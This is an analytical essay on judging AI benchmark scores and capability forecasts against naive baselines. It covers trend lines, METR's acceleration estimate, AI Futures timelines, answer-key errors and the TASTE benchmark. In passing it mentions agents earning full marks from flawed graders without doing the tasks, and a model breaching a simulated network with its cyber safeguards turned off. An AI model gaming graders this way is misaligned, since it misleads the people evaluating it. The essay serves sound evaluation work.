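
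Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* credits people who extend lines on graphs with long predicting 2026 or 2027. A projection recorded at the time would be better evidence than this recollection, which leaves out any trend lines that gave other dates.

The projection's success is less clear than the dates suggest. It estimated when scores would be equal, but the July announcement relied on finding no significant difference, which is a weaker standard. The institute had also opened the benchmark to outside developers in October 2025. Several of the systems in the July announcement came from those developers and combined multiple forecasts, so the trend in plain language models did not close the gap alone. The projection's interval was also 25 months wide, which made it easy for the date to fall within it. The projection clearly beat the no-change forecast, which implied that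 parity would never come, but it would take many more projections to show that such intervals are reliable.

### Full marks and new tests

A rising trend line in raw scores must eventually fail, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Long before scores reach that limit, progress seems to slow because the remaining questions are harder or have wrong answers in the key. Developers then replace the benchmark with a new one, on which scores start near zero. A forecaster would therefore see scores level off on the old test and fall suddenly after a switch to the new one, even though the models have kept improving.

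Indices such as Epoch AI's avoid this by placing models and questions on a common scale. In the version that the group used for mathematics, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% on a moderately hard question, but only from 95% to 98% on an easy one. The same gain in ability therefore counts equally wherever it occurs. Harder questions can join the scale as long as some models have attempted both the old questions and the new.

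The method still needs questions that the best models get wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a news story from February 2026, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an extremely wide confidence interval because it had become difficult to find hard enough tasks. It adds that progress might be speeding up but could just as easily be slowing down. For this reason, a trend line is least reliable at its newest point, which has a large influence on the forecast.

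### Testing curves on later scores

A change in the pace of progress is harder to handle than a ceiling because no choice of scale removes it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of capability: Epoch's main index, METR's task lengths, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each curve to the scores up to some date and measured its error on models released in the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test.

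On three of the four measures, the best method used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, instead of a single line. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line did best. One possible reason is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for as heavily. But the data also include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

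The pair of lines benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before they existed, and the researchers divided the data there because they knew progress had changed. The comparison also lacks an important baseline. All eight methods fit a curve through the whole series, and none is a random walk with drift, which starts from the latest score and adds the average past gain. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value was more accurate on average for technology costs, especially at short horizons. After a sudden jump, a line fitted to the whole series can lie well below the current record. Some of the single line's errors may come from this low starting point, which a random walk with drift would have avoided.

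A rough calculation with the index shows how much a break in the trend can matter. The earlier drift of 0.8 points a month predicts a record of 140.6 in August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150. The trend line predicted only a third of the rise since February, but its skill score against the no-change forecast was still 1 − (9.4/14.2)², or 0.56. The comparison is unfavorable to the trend line because it ignores the reasoning models already available in February, which gave some warning of the break. It also shows that when everyone expects a quantity to grow, beating the no-change forecast is little evidence that a forecast is good.

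### The faster pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on staff interviews and internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

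The public part is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 1.9-fold increase in pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters about as much as the noise in the data. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

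Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the data to a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make this explanation harder to defend. The forecast depends on which explanation is right. Suppose an index gained 12 points a year before October 2025 and 22.8 points in the year after, a ratio of 1.9. If the extra 10.8 points were a single jump, the natural forecast for the next year is a gain of 12 points. If the pace has changed permanently, it is 22.8, and if the pace rises by the same factor again, it is 43. All three forecasts extend something from the past, and a year of data is too little to choose confidently between them.

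A reader could object that AI has little to do with the change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, argues that the pace of OpenAI's models doubled in a similar way in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same factor, and the industry's leading edge is not moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may therefore have been late to adopt the same training method on a large scale. If so, the sensible forecast is a steeper straight line, with no reason to expect the slope to double again.

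METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. The argument from OpenAI's history explains the public scores well, while METR's view depends more on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive in that it needs no detailed model, but compounding acceleration is a much bolder assumption than constant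 drift.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has left an unusually detailed record of its predictions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems rapidly taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The 65% figure alone doesn't show whether the scenario was more accurate than a trend line. If the older trend implied half the scenario's pace, the trend line missed by 15 percentage points and the scenario by 35. If the trend implied a quarter of that pace, the trend line missed by 40 points and the scenario was slightly more accurate.

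The group's dates moved earlier throughout 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. The largest revision came three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

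METR's report was the main reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it has multiplied the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Even under the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The same evidence put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although benchmark scores had lagged behind the scenario. But METR also said it would not be surprised if the total increase were only from 1 to 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.24. The model's error would then be much smaller, and part of the revision would be a response to noise.

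Forecasters who use their information well should not be able to predict their own revisions. If they expect to raise a probability next month, they should raise it now, so the probability behaves like a random walk without drift even when AI capability has a strong upward trend. Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence that the group's revisions were predictable, because three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time. The size of the November revision is more concerning, because it came so soon after a model that had allowed for little change.

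Lifland and colleagues now rely partly on simple extrapolations. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Most of these dates depend on the same recent speed-up at one company, so they are not independent support for each other. If that speed-up was a one-time jump, several of the lines are too steep.

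## What the cases share and where the comparison with exchange rates fails

Every case so far compares a system with a method that needs no skill, but how much a system can improve on that method varies widely. An exchange-rate model has almost no room to improve on it when forecasting one month ahead, while an airline agent could score up to 62 points more than an agent that does nothing. The table compares the cases, and its last two columns assume a gain too large to be due to luck.

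| Target | Naive baseline | Ceiling | Headroom | What beating the baseline rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate a month ahead | No change | Barely above the baseline | Almost none | That the model only adds noise | Inputs known only afterwards |
| Tomorrow's share returns | Zero return | Slightly above the baseline | Very small | That the forecasts are worthless | Whether a profit survives trading costs |
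| Events with a market price | Copying the price | Unknown | Probably small | Pure copying | Whether the system only had newer news |
| Airline tasks on τ-bench | Doing nothing (38%) | 100%, less errors in the answer key | Up to 62 points | That the agent did nothing | Whether it refuses when it should |
| Concepts inside a network | The same tool on random weights | Unknown | Unknown | Patterns that need no training | Whether a linear probe does as well |
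| Novices' laboratory work | The internet without AI (6.6%) | 100% in principle | 93 points | That AI gave no help | The gain over AI search summaries |
| Next year's AI scores | No change, or the past trend | Unknown | Large above no change, unknown above the trend | That the forecast only repeats the past | Whether a change of pace will last |
| Researchers' preferences on TASTE | A coin flip (50%) | About 77%, perhaps higher | About 27 points | Guessing | Whether the researchers are right |

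### Why the same gain means different things

On a true random walk, the no-change forecast is already at the ceiling. A researcher who reports a gain over it has been lucky, has let information about the outcomes leak into the model, or has found that the series is not a random walk after all. Only the last would be a discovery, and its probability depends on how often such discoveries are there to be made. Suppose that a share π of the models under test have a real advantage, and that a test detects a real advantage 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. The probability that a reported gain is real is then

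0.8π / [0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)]

If one model in 20 has a real advantage over the baseline, which may be too high for monthly exchange rates, the probability that a measured gain is real is 46%. If nine in ten do, as is plausible for AI models on a mathematics exam, it is 99%. Leakage makes false gains more common. If it raises their rate from 5% to 20%, the two probabilities fall to 17% and 97%, so leakage lowers the probability much more where few models have a real advantage.

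Gains are more plausible in mathematics and coding than in exchange rates because the question fixes the answer, and no later news can change it. For example, a forecaster who sees only the past output of a computer's random-number generator can treat its running total as a random walk and will do no better than the no-change forecast. If the forecaster also has the program and its starting number, they can calculate every future value exactly, so the highest possible skill score rises from zero to one. An exam question likewise provides the information that determines the answer. The calculation may still take more time or computing power than anyone has, so a large possible gain doesn't guarantee that a model will soon achieve it.

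Scores on such tasks can therefore rise very fast. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the leading models' scores rose from below 1% to 99.9%, and R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. The test's developers had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after a model could win the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has worked out a game's rules generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. Forecasts of a random walk cannot improve this way, because there are no rules to work out that would predict better than the current value.

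Sometimes nobody knows beforehand whether there is any headroom. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way in. If every model had failed, the evaluators could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure. When a model broke in, with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off, its success also proved that a way in existed.

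### What a naive baseline tests when the answer is fixed

On a task with a fixed answer, a naive baseline mainly tests the scoring rule. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench because of how the benchmark graded refusals, so the score doesn't measure how predictable airline customers are.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found a similar flaw in their own data. Their benchmark asks models to choose the better of two items, such as brand designs or book covers. At first the correct answers had a position skew of 0.916, so a program that always chose the favoured side would have scored about 92% without looking at either item. After the researchers randomised the sides, the split was 0.495 to 0.505, and the same program would have scored about 50%.

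The result of a comparison with a naive baseline depends as much on the measure as on the data. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When prompted to be more critical, it recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. The benchmark's summary scores imply that only about 26% of the proposals were sound. A program that calls every proposal unsound would therefore be right about 74% of the time, compared with about 30% for the model with the first prompt and 61% with the second.

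By that measure, the model does worse than the program. But if the evaluator averages the success rates on sound and unsound proposals, the program scores 50% and the model scores 53% and 65%. The second measure is better here because it gives no credit for knowing which answer is more common. An evaluator who calculated the program's score on both measures would see this before testing any model.

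### A proof that needs no baseline

Some results need no comparison with a baseline. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

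The certificate rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in the library. Several separate programs then checked the logic, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid one.

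Guessing has no realistic chance of passing these checks, and nobody could have leaked a proof that did not yet exist. A proof is also equally valid whether it was found on the first attempt or the thousandth, whereas an exchange-rate model that beats the random walk on the thousandth attempt has probably done so by luck.

Checks on the formal statement serve the same purpose as running a do-nothing agent on a benchmark. If someone had misstated the hypothesis in Lean in a way that made the formal version trivially true, a short, worthless proof would have passed every check on the logic. Evaluators of formal proofs therefore need to examine the statement as carefully as the proof.

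A comparison is needed when the claim is about the AI system instead of the theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press coverage that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. To find out how often Claude can prove such theorems, an evaluator would need to know how many it had tried. To find out how much Claude adds to a mathematician's work, the evaluator would need a comparison group, as in the trial with novices.

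Proofs that only people can read are harder to judge. Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, posted the same day as Alpöge's. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### Markets react to a discovery

Exchange rates also differ from exams in that trading limits how predictable they can be. When traders find a predictable pattern, they trade on it until the remaining profit no longer covers their costs. If a currency's daily shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5% and a trade costs 0.02%, competition should leave a predictable daily movement of no more than about 0.02%, apart from any part that offsets interest or rewards risk. The highest possible skill score against the no-change forecast is then about (0.02/0.5)², or 0.0016. Once enough traders use a better forecasting method, their trades lower this maximum further.

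Traders' responses to a forecasting method reduce the gains from it, but a method for solving quadratic equations on an exam works as well after a million students have learned it as before. Developers do respond to a benchmark by training models on similar questions, which raises scores on the old test, and evaluators respond by writing harder questions.

Tests of safeguards are more like markets, because attackers change their methods when a defence works. A model that resists every attack on a fixed list may fail against next month's attacks, just as a trading rule can fail once other traders learn it. This is another reason to prefer safety tests in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies.

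### Errors in the answer key

Although a mathematics question has a definite answer, the answer key may contain the wrong one. The effect of such errors on a two-option test is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of questions that a model truly gets right and e the share of wrong labels, and suppose that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the key. The model gets credit when both are right or both are wrong, so

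score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and therefore

score − ½ = (a − ½)(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and every gain over guessing shrinks by a fifth. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 58%.

On questions with open answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so the score is close to a(1 − e). Errors in the key distort comparisons most when models are close to 100% accurate. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that is truly right 98% of the time scores 95.1%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 96.0%. The second model makes half as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is only a fifth lower.

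A high score is also some evidence that the answer key is accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Unless the model had seen the answers or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, no more than about 2% of the key can be wrong. A score higher than the share of the key that an audit finds correct suggests leakage, because a model that reproduces wrong answers may have memorised them.

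Errors can be much more common than this. The cleaned version of τ-bench's airline test keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks, although a task can be ambiguous without having a wrong answer. Labels that depend on human judgement are harder to correct, because an auditor may just hold a different opinion. *SoundnessBench* took its original labels from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then had experts judge some of the proposals again. It scores the same model outputs against the original labels, against the experts' labels, and on only the proposals where the two agree. Because the outputs are the same, any difference in score must come from the labels or the choice of proposals. The proposals where the labels agree should have the fewest label errors, but they probably exclude the hardest cases.

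### TASTE as a borderline case

*TASTE*, the test in which models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, falls between an exam and a market. Each pair has a recorded answer, but that answer is one researcher's opinion. Before Baig and colleagues filtered the data, other researchers agreed with such opinions only 53% of the time, little better than a coin flip. The 77% on the final benchmark comes from keeping only choices that a researcher made with strong confidence after a discussion, and with a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale, so most of the room to beat a coin flip was created by the filters.

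Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone did not know of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views about what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading would not settle these, and the disagreements about value may have no right answer.

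The 77% could also understate the ceiling. Suppose that there is a shared view of each pair, and that each of two researchers independently matches it with probability q. They agree when both match it or both miss it:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q = 0.87. A model that always knew the shared view would match the labels 87% of the time, ten points more than another researcher would. With that ceiling, the best model's ten-point gain covers 27% of the headroom, compared with 37% of the distance to the human level. The human level is itself uncertain. Baig and colleagues limited how often each proposal could appear, and a different choice of which pairs to remove would have put it anywhere from 70% to 82%. The same gain would then cover between 50% and 31% of the distance.

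The gain is no more certain than the ceiling. Flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs gives a score with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points. If Fable 5 had judged each pair once, its 60% would be 1.9 standard errors above chance. But Baig and colleagues averaged its judgements over both orders of the proposals and two versions of the prompt. Averaging reduces the effect of order, which could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, but adds no pairs.

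Flipping a coin for every pair also gives a baseline whose score varies too little, because the pairs overlap. Two proposals can differ by two points on a scale from 1 to 5 only if one of them scored 1, 4 or 5. Only 14 of the 50 proposals in the benchmark did, so every pair includes at least one of those 14. A program that ranks all 50 proposals at random will tend to do well or badly on all the pairs that share a proposal.

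Suppose the researchers prefer proposal A to both B and C. The program gets both pairs right if it happens to rank A first of the three, which has probability 1/3. Two separate coin flips would both be right with probability 1/4. The results for the two pairs therefore have a correlation of (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4), or 1/3. Across the whole benchmark, correlations like this raise the standard deviation of the program's score from 5.2 points to roughly 9 or 10.

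Measured against random rankings, Fable 5's lead is only about one standard deviation, and a random ranking would do as well about 15% of the time. Its 69% on pairs that answered different questions, which looked strong against coin flips, is about two standard deviations above chance. In a second version of the test, the model scored one proposal at a time, which makes a random ranking an especially suitable baseline, and Fable 5 got 58%. The 19 models' scores, from about 41% to 60%, are closer together than 19 unrelated random rankings would usually be, but the models probably share many opinions.

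A rerun did not strengthen the case for skill. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) found that two other new models scored near chance. Luck is as likely to produce a score somewhat below 50% as one somewhat above it. At the conventional threshold, a score is significantly below chance only if it is 39% or lower for coin-flipping, or about 31% or lower for a random ranking.

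Even a high score would have limited meaning, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and a model could gain a lot by learning that person's preferences. Baig and colleagues showed some models examples of the researchers' choices and found that the models often used crude rules, such as ones based on which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Where the comparison with exchange rates holds

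The lessons of the 1983 exchange-rate study apply best where the best achievable accuracy is low or unknown and there is little data. Event forecasting is the clearest case because the market price already reflects most of what the public knows, later events decide the outcome, and a small gain in accuracy over the price could easily be luck.

Judging research has the same problems whenever the standard is what other researchers will prefer or do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas through 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short, though they had less trouble finding the directions researchers would take than choosing the concrete approaches.

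This is a forecast, and a natural no-change baseline is to submit the community's 2025 papers as proposals for 2026. An evaluator could estimate the ceiling by randomly splitting the 2026 papers in half and measuring how closely the halves match. Without the baseline's score and the ceiling, it is hard to tell how much of the agents' shortfall was avoidable.

Research choices can also have outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether an experiment works. A model could be good at choosing experiments that work but poor at predicting which proposals a researcher will like, so a low score on *TASTE* does not show that it would choose experiments badly.

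The comparison also holds for small differences between successive models. If two models each score about p on n questions and their errors are independent, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For two models near 90% on a 100-question test, that is 4.2 points. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 92% requires about 3,200 questions.

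Comparing the models question by question helps, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose only six of the 100 questions separate the two models, and the newer model gets four of them right. Its lead is two points, with a standard error of √6, or about 2.4 points, so this is still no evidence of improvement.

In the Zero Energy tests, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly real, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Astra may be luck. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 tests, GPT-6 Astra passed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed none. If the tests were independent, distributing 11 passes at random among the 23 uninterrupted tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would give all of them to GPT-6 Astra less than once in a million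 times. The results give no reason to rank the two Astra models, since even 12 passes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

Changing how a score is calculated can shift it by as much as the difference between models. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Within about three hours, the model's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that would make comparisons more meaningful. The older model's rate went from about three times the newer one's to nearly five times, though neither model had changed.

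Mixed results across several tests are also common when two models are close in ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model's biological abilities were better than its predecessors' in some respects and worse in others, with no distinct step up. Someone who selected only the improved scores could report a gain from the same data.

### Whether naive baselines matter for strong models

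Naive baselines have arguably become unimportant for the best models. On a test with four options per question, the correction for guessing lowers a score of 40% to 20%, but lowers 98% only to 97.3%. For a model with a near-perfect score, the quality of the answer key and the difficulty of the remaining questions matter much more than this correction.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how little a correction for chance can help at that point. The paper estimates the length of the tasks that the model can complete half the time without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left few failures from which to estimate a limit. The estimate was 7.2 hours, with a 95% interval that began at 13 minutes and had no upper bound. The method had already corrected for guessing, and only harder questions could have narrowed the interval.

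A demanding human standard can be more useful than a naive baseline. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's index of general ability, met the standard the group sets for its employees. Showing that the models beat a program that submits a blank page would add nothing to that result.

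This argument is right about using naive baselines to measure how good a strong model is, but weaker about using them to check a test. A score of 100% can come from an excellent agent or from a grader that accepts anything, and on SWE-Lancer an agent could get full marks without completing any task. Stronger agents are also more likely to find such flaws. If a trivial agent earns any points, the grader has a fault, which a strong model's high score would hide.

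Strong models can also be weak at particular tasks. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents when they scored about as well as a coin flip on *TASTE*.
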